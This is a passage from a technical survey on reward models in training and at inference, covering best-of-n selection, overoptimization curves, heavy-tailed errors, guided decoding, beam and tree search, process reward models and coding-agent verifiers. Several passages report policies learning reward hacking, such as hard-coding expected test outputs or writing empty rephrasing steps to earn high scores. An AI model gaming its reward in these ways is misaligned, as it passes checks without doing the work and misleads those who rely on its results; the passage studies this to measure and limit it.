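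At 256 responses per step, a flaw with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the judge always accepts has an exposure of 0.26. That is about a seventh of the lowest exposure at which a pattern took hold, so a training run of this length would probably have finished without exploiting the flaw. With best-of-64, the flaw would appear among the samples for 6% of requests on the first day of deployment. Even at the policy's natural rate of about 1 in 9,000, about 0.7% of sets of 64 responses would contain one of the 14 patterns. The comparison with training is loose because these judges only accept or reject, while a graded reward model can score a flawed response above every good one.

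Exploitation also depends on the training prompts. Lyu and colleagues saw none on easy problems, even for some patterns with high exposure. Most answers in a group were already accepted on those problems, so normalization gave an accepted exploit little advantage. On hard problems the advantage was about 2.6 times as large. Training on easy prompts can therefore leave a flaw unexploited, and the developer may later use selection because some user requests are hard.

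However, a flaw that is rare at the start of training may not stay rare. In one coding environment in *SimHack* (2026), many early programs that passed only the example tests were simply incorrect, and far fewer had the expected outputs written directly into the code, but the hard-coded programs came to dominate training. After a longer run, the same developer might have judged the reward model very differently.

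### Light and heavy tails

Comparing the two models above, normal errors and one extreme flaw, suggests that the damage depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) made this precise in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by distinguishing heavy-tailed from light-tailed errors. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. For example, errors that exceed x with probability 1/x³ are heavy-tailed, while normal errors are light-tailed.

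When errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty doesn't guarantee that a policy with a high proxy reward is any better than the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. They construct it by giving slightly more probability to the most overrated responses. Under the 1/x³ rule, one response in 10^18 is overrated by more than a million. A policy that gives such responses once in 100,000 times raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The other 99,999 times, it behaves like the original policy, so its true quality hardly changes. They call a huge proxy reward with no real gain "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

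Best-of-n can't reach that policy because it never multiplies a response's probability by more than n, but heavy-tailed errors can still make it useless. Kwa and colleagues also analyze a rule that accepts only responses above a score threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does when n is large. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the accepted responses returns to that of the original policy as the threshold rises. Nearly every response that passes a very high threshold does so because of a huge error, and such errors are as likely on poor responses as on good ones.

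The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty then raises the true reward without limit. Raising the score threshold does the same under a slightly stricter condition on the tail.

This result depends heavily on the reward model's errors being independent of response quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that is exact for very good and very bad responses and noisy for middling ones. Although its errors average zero at every level of quality, middling responses with large positive errors reach very high scores more often than excellent responses do, so almost all the highest-scoring responses are middling.

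To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. One, with 7 billion parameters, scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

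This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but does not rule out rare flaws. A sample of 16,000 has an 85% chance of missing a response with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Best-of-64 would draw that response in about 640 of every million requests. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of quality. They think dependence between the two is the likely reason Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

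### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments are the foundational measurement of overoptimization. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they held back 10% for validation. On the rest, they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n and PPO, and treated the gold model's scores of the results as the true reward.

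Averaged over many prompts, the true reward rose and then fell under both methods. An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce this shape. As Wahi notes, Khalaf and colleagues' later analysis of selection also allows the true reward to improve throughout, to decline from the start, or to decline and then improve. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gain in true reward:

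best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. a sets the early rise, and b sets how quickly the gain is lost. Gao and colleagues connect a with the optimizer's curse, which makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy. They attribute b mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For best-of-n, a rose and b fell smoothly as reward models got larger, so selecting with a larger model helped more and did less damage at a given n.

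Under the best-of-n curve, the entire gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, compared with about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning curve.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the new data followed the curve. This advance prediction is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to existing data would be, although it covers a single setting.

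Results for individual prompts are much noisier. In one example, a small proxy with 12 million parameters selected among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its top choice from 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice from 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes that the gold model scored slightly higher than "A sponge", so the gold model's scores are evidently imperfect too.

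### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

In the same experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to damage it. At 3 nats, best-of-n had achieved far more optimization. This is consistent with the result that the fully trained policy has the highest score for its divergence, because PPO does not find that policy. Each PPO step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and much of the accumulated change is unrelated to the score. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

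Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good scale for comparisons within one method but a poor one for comparisons between methods. A change in the policy can add KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. They therefore warn against treating selection as the more aggressive method just because its curve rises and falls sooner when plotted against KL divergence.

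The proxy score is a fairer scale because it is the quantity both methods raise. On that scale the two methods looked similar, and best-of-n was not clearly more damaging. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same true reward, but it peaked at a higher true reward than best-of-n.

The evidence has limits. Gao and colleagues used mostly default PPO settings and no KL penalty in these runs. When they tried a penalty, it acted like early stopping and did not improve the true reward at a given divergence, though they suspected this result depended on the settings. The proxies also shared the gold model's architecture, so they may have shared some of its mistakes. The results were averages over prompts, which a flaw affecting one response in 100,000 would barely change.

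Policy size made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Training the reward models on more comparisons helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance.

### What later measurements add

Quality can also rise and then fall without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization and related methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, without first fitting a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with up to 6.9 billion parameters using these methods and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with human-written ones. Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further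 from their starting point. When the training objective allowed a lot of movement, the best results came after only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted the results well, but a curve of the best-of-n form fitted about equally well, so the shape of the decline doesn't identify the method that caused it.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their theory puts a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

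gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among the policy's responses, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. As a check on the KL term, best-of-64 with a perfect score gains 2.34 standard deviations in the normal model, just below the ceiling of 2.52 at 3.2 nats. With an imperfect score, the data term eventually sets the ceiling, and further optimization can't raise it.

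Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. The highest true reward that selection reached grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since 500 times as much data raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted barely better than log M, and slightly worse when the labels were noisy. It fitted better than log M for the two larger proxies.

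The same rule held when they replaced best-of-n with the fully trained policy from the exponential formula, which they computed by reweighting 8,192 existing samples per prompt, without any training. The result supports the view that the two methods face the same limit from the data, but it doesn't show how an actual training run behaves or what happens with responses too rare to appear in the samples.

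The theory also gives a rough guide to choosing n. Under the theory, the useful KL budget is around log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so if p stays fixed, n can grow at most about in proportion to M. A developer going from 64 samples to 640 should expect to need at least ten times as much comparison data before the extra samples are worth scoring.

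## Guided decoding and search over partial answers

Best-of-n compares responses only after the policy has finished them. A reward model can also score unfinished responses, called prefixes, to decide how the policy continues. In guided decoding, these scores adjust the choice of each next token or step. When the system compares several prefixes and drops the worst, the method is usually called search. Search can save computation because the system stops extending solutions that went wrong early. But it needs good scores for unfinished text, which most reward models were not trained on.

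### Tokens, beams and trees

The simplest method works on single tokens. At each position the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token v, and the system adds a scaled reward score to the logarithm of that probability:

adjusted score of v = log π(v | x, prefix) + w × r(x, prefix + v)

The developer sets the weight w. Converting the adjusted scores back into probabilities multiplies each token's original probability by exp(w × r), where r is the reward model's score for that token, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 0. With w = 1, the second token's probability rises from 30% to 54%. With w = 3, it rises to 90%.

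Scoring the whole vocabulary would take a lot of compute. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, scored only the 10 most probable tokens at each position. They estimate that with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a reward model about a twentieth of its size, scoring these tokens adds 47% to the compute per token, compared with 900% for best-of-10. With a much smaller policy and the same kind of reward model, guidance added 430%.

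For mathematics, developers usually score whole steps, such as one line of a solution. A model that does this is a process reward model. Beam search uses it to keep several partial solutions alive at once. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used this version:

```
beam_search(problem, N, M):
    prefixes = N first steps sampled from the policy
    repeat until all solutions are finished, or for 40 rounds:
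        score every prefix with the process reward model
        keep the N/M prefixes with the highest scores
        sample M next steps for each prefix kept
    add up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer
    return the answer with the highest total
```

With N = 16 and M = 4, the system samples 16 first steps, keeps the best four, and samples four continuations of each, which gives 16 prefixes again. Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search. To score a step, the policy first writes up to k further steps, and the process reward model's score at the end of that continuation becomes the score for the original step.

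Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo made famous, can return to a branch that looked weak at first. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, applied it to single tokens. Each node of their tree is a prefix and each edge is a token. Before committing to the next token, the system runs a number of simulations, each with four stages:

1. Select: starting from the current prefix, move down the tree, at each node taking the token with the largest Q + c × p × √N / (1 + N′). Q is the token's estimated value so far, p is its probability under the policy, N and N′ count the visits to the node and to the token's own node, and c is a constant.
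2. Expand: on reaching an unexplored node, attach the policy's k most probable next tokens.
3. Evaluate: score the prefix at that node.
4. Back up: update the estimates and visit counts along the path to the root.

The second term in the selection rule shrinks as a token collects visits, so the search also tries plausible tokens it has visited less often. After the simulations, the system picks the next token according to the visit counts. On one task, Liu and colleagues ran 50 simulations per token. By their naive estimate, this is 100 times slower than ordinary decoding, though the system can reuse part of the tree for the next token.

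### How repeated selection compounds

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as probable, but selecting at every step can exceed that limit. If the system samples m candidates at each of T steps and keeps the best, each selection can make a step up to m times as probable, so the whole response can become up to m^T times as probable. For m = 4 and T = 10, that is a factor of more than a million, although the system generates only as much text as four complete responses.

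The KL divergence adds up in the same way. Each choice among four candidates adds at most log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64 nats, so ten choices add at most 6.4 nats. Best-of-n would need about 1,600 complete responses to reach the same bound.

Guided decoding is very useful if the score is good. For example, a policy might write a correct next step half the time on a ten-step problem where any wrong step spoils the solution. One sample would then succeed 0.1% of the time. With a perfect score, best-of-4 would succeed 0.4% of the time, and choosing the best of four candidates at every step would succeed 52% of the time.

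The same arithmetic applies to flaws in the reward model. Suppose a process reward model overrates steps that merely restate the problem, and the policy writes such a step 10% of the time. The chance that all ten steps of a response are restatements is 1 in 10 billion, so best-of-16 will almost never include such a response. If the system instead picks the best of 16 candidates at each step, it finds and selects a restatement 81% of the time, and 13% of its responses consist entirely of restatements. The optimizer's curse now applies at every step, so errors that were too rare to matter when choosing among finished responses become common.

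Keeping several prefixes makes each choice less drastic. But ordinary beam search never returns to a prefix it has dropped, so one bad round of scores can eliminate every prefix that could have led to a correct answer.

### Reward models on unfinished text

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the scores of complete responses, so two reward models that agree on every complete response have the same loss, however much they disagree on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues state as a theorem that a reward model minimizing this loss can give any score to a prefix. In their extreme example, the reward model scores every prefix 0 until the last token. Guided decoding would then be identical to ordinary sampling until the last token, when it is too late to change much.

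The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network probably scores a nearly complete answer much as it scores the complete one. Its scores on shorter prefixes may also carry some information. How much they carry has to be measured, and good results on complete responses aren't enough to determine it.

It is possible to write down what the prefix score should be. For guided decoding to reproduce the fully trained policy from the exponential formula, it has to multiply the probability of each next token by

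average of exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all completions y that the original policy would write after that token

There are exponentially many completions, so nobody can compute this average exactly. Rashid and colleagues instead trained a reward model on prefixes. They cut both responses in a comparison to the same length and assumed that the preferred response also had the preferred beginning. This is often false for a particular pair, since the difference may lie in the final sentence. With unlimited data, though, the gap between two prefixes' scores determines the probability that a response beginning with the first beats a response beginning with the second.

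Decoding with scores from a reward model trained on partial answers still doesn't reproduce ordinary reward training. Rashid and colleagues prove that this decoding follows a ratio of two reward-trained policies, one for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes a token shorter, so no single trained policy matches it at every position.

They tested the methods with a separate reward model as judge, averaging over 100 samples. Scores are comparable only within a column.

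| Method | Summaries (GPT2-large) | Dialogue (Llama 2 7B) | General instructions (Zephyr 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Guided, reward model trained on full responses | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Guided, reward model trained on prefixes | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

The reward model trained on full responses helped, so its prefix scores weren't arbitrary in practice. Training on prefixes clearly improved the summaries, and GPT-4 preferred them in 73% of comparisons. The gain in dialogue, 0.09, is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.19. Best-of-10 won by a wide margin on two of the three tasks. A developer who has an ordinary reward model and the compute for ten samples would probably get better results by ranking finished responses than by guiding tokens.

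### Value functions

A value function has a defined meaning on every prefix:

V(x, prefix) = average of r(x, y) over completions y written by a given policy

The value of a prefix depends on the policy that will complete it. Suppose that after prefix A the policy earns a reward of 10 in 20% of completions and 0 in the rest, while after prefix B it always earns 4. The values are 2 and 4, so a search guided by the value function drops A. This is correct for a system that will write only one completion, but a system that will write three and keep the best should prefer A, where the best of three earns 4.9 on average.

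*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) defines a prefix's value as the expected best reward from N completions, where N is the sampling budget. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) removes the limit on N and trains a model to score each prefix by its best possible completion. This target no longer depends on which completions the policy tends to generate, so a prefix may get a high score for an ending that the policy would never produce. Maximizing a learned reward over all completions also tends to pick out the reward's worst overestimates.

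PPO trains a value model alongside the policy and uses its predictions to judge whether a response is turning out better or worse than expected. Developers usually discard the value model when training ends, but Liu and colleagues kept it and used it to evaluate partial responses in Monte Carlo tree search. Their method reuses part of the training apparatus at deployment, though not the reward model itself.

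Their most detailed experiment had GPT2-large continue negative text in a positive tone. They used the same sentiment classifier to supply the reward in PPO training and to measure success.

| Method | Positive continuations |
|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52.4% |
| Best-of-50, ranked by the value model | 51.5% |
| Best-of-50, ranked by the reward model | 72.2% |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% |
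| Tree search with the value model | 86.7% |

The value model was useless for ranking finished text but guided a search better than the reward model did. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO does not train the value model to match the reward of a finished response. So the two models are not interchangeable, even though PPO training uses both and each outputs a single number.

The reward model did well on prefixes here, perhaps because half a sentence often already has a recognizable sentiment. It did worse in a chatbot experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. The PPO policy alone had an average reward of 1.718. Tree search raised this to 1.753 when guided by the value model but lowered it to 1.700 when guided by the reward model.

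The search optimized the same score that measured success, so the 86.7% overstates the benefit to readers. Human judges found the searched text more positive than the policy's own text (49% against 27%, with the rest ties), but somewhat less relevant to the prompt (37% against 44%). Relevance fell further when the goal was negative text (30% against 50%). Training with PPO for nine times as many steps reached almost the same success rate, 86.3%, but the output was less fluent by an automatic measure.

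Reusing a value model also requires details of the training run, because the model predicts the reward after the KL penalty, on the scale used in that run. If the developer no longer knows the final β or how the run rescaled its rewards, the search has to omit the penalty, which Liu and colleagues warn increases the risk of reward hacking. Some training methods, including direct preference optimization, produce no value model.

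### Larger search budgets

In mathematics, many process reward models are value functions. Snell and colleagues first trained a process reward model on the public step labels from Lightman and colleagues, in which people had marked individual steps as correct or not. They found it easy to exploit, even with best-of-n, and suspected a mismatch between the labeled solutions, which GPT-4 had written, and those of their own policy, a version of PaLM 2. They then had their policy complete each partial solution many times and trained the process reward model to predict how often the completions would succeed. The model's score for a step therefore estimates that policy's chance of reaching the right answer from there.

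Snell and colleagues compared best-of-n, beam search and lookahead search on 500 competition problems, with budgets of up to 256 generations. Beam search was much better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same compute. Its scores should have been more accurate, but the extra steps used up the budget, and Snell and colleagues also blame over-optimization of the process reward model. Some solutions found by search ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

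The results varied greatly with problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the policy solved them, and ran beam search and best-of-n with 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations.

| Difficulty for the policy | Beam search compared with best-of-n |
|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search got worse as the budget grew, and best-of-n did not |
| Groups 3 and 4 | Beam search was consistently better |
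| Group 5 (hardest) | Neither made much progress |

On easy problems, the policy already generates many correct solutions, so search adds little and mostly amplifies the process reward model's errors. On harder problems, correct solutions are rare enough that guidance helps more than its errors hurt. Choosing the method by problem difficulty nearly matched best-of-64 with only 16 generations, though that count excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

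Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, seem at first to find the opposite pattern. They compared beam search with plain repeated sampling on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The table gives the difference in percentage points for DeepSeekMath 7B, by official problem difficulty level. The value model learned from final answers, and the process reward model from step labels.

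| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search helped at every difficulty level with one finished solution but hurt at every level with 32, generally more on harder problems. The comparison favored search, which sampled eight candidate steps for each prefix it kept and so generated about eight times as much text per finished solution. When Yu and colleagues held out the hardest problems from training and tested on them, the value model's deficit at 32 solutions grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

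In 77% to 89% of the problems that value-guided search failed to solve, the policy had produced a workable prefix at some step, but the value model ranked every such prefix too low to be kept. Generating more candidates made workable first steps available on more problems, but the verifiers selected them only slightly more often, and sometimes less often. Sampling prefixes at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, kept a workable prefix more often than always taking the highest-scoring ones. The gain was 1.6 to 2.0 points on grade-school problems and up to 11.8 points on unfamiliar competition problems.

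The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which credits repeated sampling for every correct solution it produces, as if a perfect judge would then pick it out. That is the right measure when a proof checker is available. Snell and colleagues measured whether the one answer chosen by an imperfect scorer was correct, which is closer to what matters to a user asking an ordinary question. On a hard problem, beam search can improve the returned answer while also discarding correct solutions that best-of-n would have generated but not selected. Both studies found that the advantage of search fades as the budget grows. Yu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter verifiers and noisy step labels, and did not test whether larger verifiers or more data would postpone the decline.

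More recent work suggests that the quality of the scorer determines how wide a search can usefully be. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept four partial answers at each step, sampled 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each from Qwen3-1.7B, and compared several process reward models on two sets of mathematics problems. The paper's own model is trained on both step labels and final answers. With 12 continuations and a 4-billion-parameter scorer, it beat a value model trained only on final answers by 4.9% on both sets. A scorer trained on automatic step labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the width of the search.

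Outside mathematics, there is often no final answer to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore had a language model use a rubric to rate the potential of each partial response from 0 to 100. Results improved in every setting when the search generated 20 candidates per step and kept five, rather than generating 4 and keeping one. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, however, the search did worse than generating a single response, particularly at the smaller budgets. Best-of-n with the same kind of judge improved steadily as n grew.

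Beam search can also be done without a reward model. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes a variant that returns the finished response with the highest estimated probability under the policy. Its guarantee doesn't depend on a reward model's accuracy, but it applies to finding the most probable response, which may be incorrect.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends beam search for hard questions on a small budget, and Monte Carlo tree search only when the problem is complex and the reward model is at least 90% accurate. This advice fits the results of Snell and colleagues. However, no single accuracy threshold can be sufficient, because the damage from the reward model's errors also depends on which prefixes they fall on and how many times the system selects.

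### Step rewards for both search and training

A process reward model that can guide a search can also supply rewards for each step during reinforcement learning. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) looked for a step reward that would suit both uses. They argue that it should measure progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of success, known in reinforcement learning as the step's advantage.

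Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of success, and its next step lowers the chance to 55%. Another has a 30% chance, and its next step raises it to 50%. A beam search that ranks by value prefers the first, although the latest step was a mistake. Ranking by progress alone would have the reverse fault, because a bad solution can improve a lot and remain bad. Setlur and colleagues add the two together:

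step score = chance of success under the policy + α × progress under a prover

The prover is a second policy that attempts to finish the solution. It has to differ from the first policy because, in training, measuring progress with the first policy itself adds nothing to the gradient that final answers already supply. It also can't be so weak that it fails from every partial solution, or so strong that it succeeds from every one, because then its success rate wouldn't change from step to step.

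Best-of-K versions of the original policy make convenient provers. If the policy has a chance q of succeeding from some prefix, the best of K attempts with a perfect judge succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. A step that raises q from 10% to 20% raises the best-of-4 rate from 34% to 59%, which is a much clearer signal, but raises the best-of-32 rate only from 97% to 99.9%. A prover must be able to distinguish between the policy's steps. Razin and colleagues similarly found that a good training reward must give clearly different scores to the responses a policy actually gives.

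On mathematics problems with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, beam search with the combined score was over 8% more accurate than reranking complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the combined score improved accuracy by over 6% compared with rewarding only final answers, and needed five to six times fewer samples. The same formula worked in both roles, but Setlur and colleagues did not use one trained scorer for both. The best-of-4 policy was the best prover for search. In training, they used ordinary fine-tuned models as provers, and the smallest worked best even for the larger policy.

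They also trained a policy by rewarding steps for a strong prover's chance of success, instead of its progress, and the policy learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so each empty step earned a high reward. A search using the same score would favor the same empty steps.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, decided against step rewards for large-scale training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its reasoning model, gives three reasons in a discussion of unsuccessful attempts. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the pipeline. The report says process reward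 models are good at reranking responses and assisting guided search, but that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small compared with the added computation.

This conflicts with the assumption that a score needs to be better for selection than for training. A plausible reason is that a long training run can make a rare flaw common, while reranking a few responses cannot. That argument fits deep search less well, because deep search selects many times within one response. *DeepSeek-R1* cites Snell and colleagues for guided search and reports no measurements of its own on the point, so it adds only a developer's judgment to their evidence.

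DeepSeek had a similar experience when it tried using Monte Carlo tree search to produce better training solutions, then training the policy and value model on them and repeating the process, as AlphaGo's successors had done. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek capped the number at each node, which left the model stuck in local optima. The value model was also hard to train well enough to keep improving the policy. DeepSeek concluded that tree search with an already trained value model can improve answers at inference, but that repeated self-improvement through search remained unsolved.

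Process reward models also require computation at deployment, which grows with the number and length of the solutions. The most accurate ones write out their reasoning about each step before scoring it. *GICA* (Amiri et al.) reduces the computation needed to rank finished solutions by choosing adaptively which steps to check. It matched the accuracy of checking every step, with 4.6 times fewer verifier calls than competing adaptive methods.

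## Experiments with one reward model in both roles

A developer who wants to reuse a training reward model needs evidence that a score that has trained a policy well will also choose well among outputs. The clearest experiment on the subject examined the reverse, whether a verifier that selects well can also train a policy. It began with two verifiers that selected equally well and found that only one of them could train a policy. Other studies measured both training and selection, and two recent ones on grader error tested only training.

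### Equal in selection, unequal in training

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, set out to build one verifier for coding agents that would suit both uses. A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, and a trajectory is the full record of one attempt. Their verifier is a language model that reads a trajectory and answers YES or NO to whether the attempt resolved the task. Its score is

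score = P(YES) / ( P(YES) + P(NO) )

which lies between 0 and 1. The labels for training it came from each task's tests, but the verifier runs no code.

When two early, small-scale versions of a verifier, A and B, chose among an agent's attempts, A raised the success rate by 4.7 points and B by 4.5. When they supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

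Two further measures separated the verifiers. The first is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's. The second is expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping attempts with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that succeeded. If attempts with scores around 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.3. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups, and A's was about a third of B's. (In one sentence Shum and colleagues write "Model A" where they clearly mean B.)

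Best-of-n selection can return a correct attempt even when the verifier separates correct from incorrect attempts poorly. Suppose a verifier scores four attempts 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and only the first and last are correct. Best-of-4 returns a correct attempt, but the AUC is only 0.5, because the correct attempts win two of their four comparisons with incorrect ones. In GRPO, the normalized advantages would be 0.88, 0.56, 0.24 and −1.69, so training would make both incorrect attempts more probable and one of the correct attempts much less probable.

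### What AUC and calibration leave open

Shum and colleagues conclude that a training reward needs good separation and calibration as well as good selection. Their comparison can't show whether B's weaker separation or its weaker calibration mattered more, since B was worse on both. The case for calibration is also weaker than it looks, because their main training runs used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares attempts within a group. A verifier that overstated every score by 0.2 would therefore give the same training signal as a calibrated one.

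AUC has a different weakness. It was computed over all 16,000 trajectories (32 attempts at each of 500 tasks), so a verifier gets credit for recognizing which tasks are easy. If an agent solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a verifier that scores every attempt with its task's success rate is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.90. But it is useless both for training and for choosing among outputs, because all attempts at the same task get the same score.

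Some of their other results fit this interpretation. They trained verifiers on different mixtures of successful and failed attempts and had them choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, one of Alibaba's coding models. A verifier with a calibration error of 0.121 reached a success rate of 71.0%, and one with an error of 0.541 reached 70.6%. Calibration barely affected the result, as one would expect, because selection depends only on how the verifier ranks the attempts. AUC did not reliably predict success after selection either. On attempts by the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an earlier verifier from the SWE-Gym project and the final SWE-RM had similar AUCs, 0.776 and 0.783. Selecting with the SWE-Gym verifier gave a success rate of 51.2% and selecting with SWE-RM gave 62.0%, compared with 51.6% for a single attempt.

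Part of that difference may come from the length of text a verifier can read. In a separate test, a verifier limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, and selecting with it gave 67.4%. When the limit was 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and selecting with it gave 74.4%.

The amount of training data also affected selection. Verifiers trained on more than about 20,000 trajectories generally chose better as the number of candidates grew, but those trained on fewer than about 5,000 could choose worse. Shum and colleagues attribute this to attempts unlike any in the training data, which turn up more often among many candidates. Increasing the training data from 25,000 to 100,000 trajectories improved selection only a little, though it continued to improve separation.

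### The final SWE-RM in each role

The finished verifier has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% and Qwen3-Coder-Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%.

For training, Shum and colleagues combined it with the tasks' tests. An attempt earned 1 plus the verifier's score if it passed the tests, the score alone if it finished but failed them, and the score minus 0.5 if it never finished. The policy trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified problems in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% when only the tests supplied the reward. Training on the verifier alone made faster progress at first but leveled off lower than the combination. The same ordering at the top appeared on other benchmarks:

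| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM and tests | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM is therefore a good scorer in both roles, but the best training reward combined its score with test results. Under that reward, an attempt that passes the tests earns at least 1 and one that fails earns at most 1, so SWE-RM's mistakes can reorder attempts within each group but can't put a failure above a success. At deployment, SWE-RM usually has to work without that protection, and the selection results show that it can, at least on these benchmarks.

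### Accuracy and benchmark scores as predictors

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, before they have tried it in either role. The experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, which found accuracy a better guide to best-of-n results than to PPO results, contains some qualifications that matter here. They measured the outcome as a share of the possible gain:

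share = (true reward after optimizing the proxy − starting true reward) / (true reward after optimizing the true reward − starting true reward)

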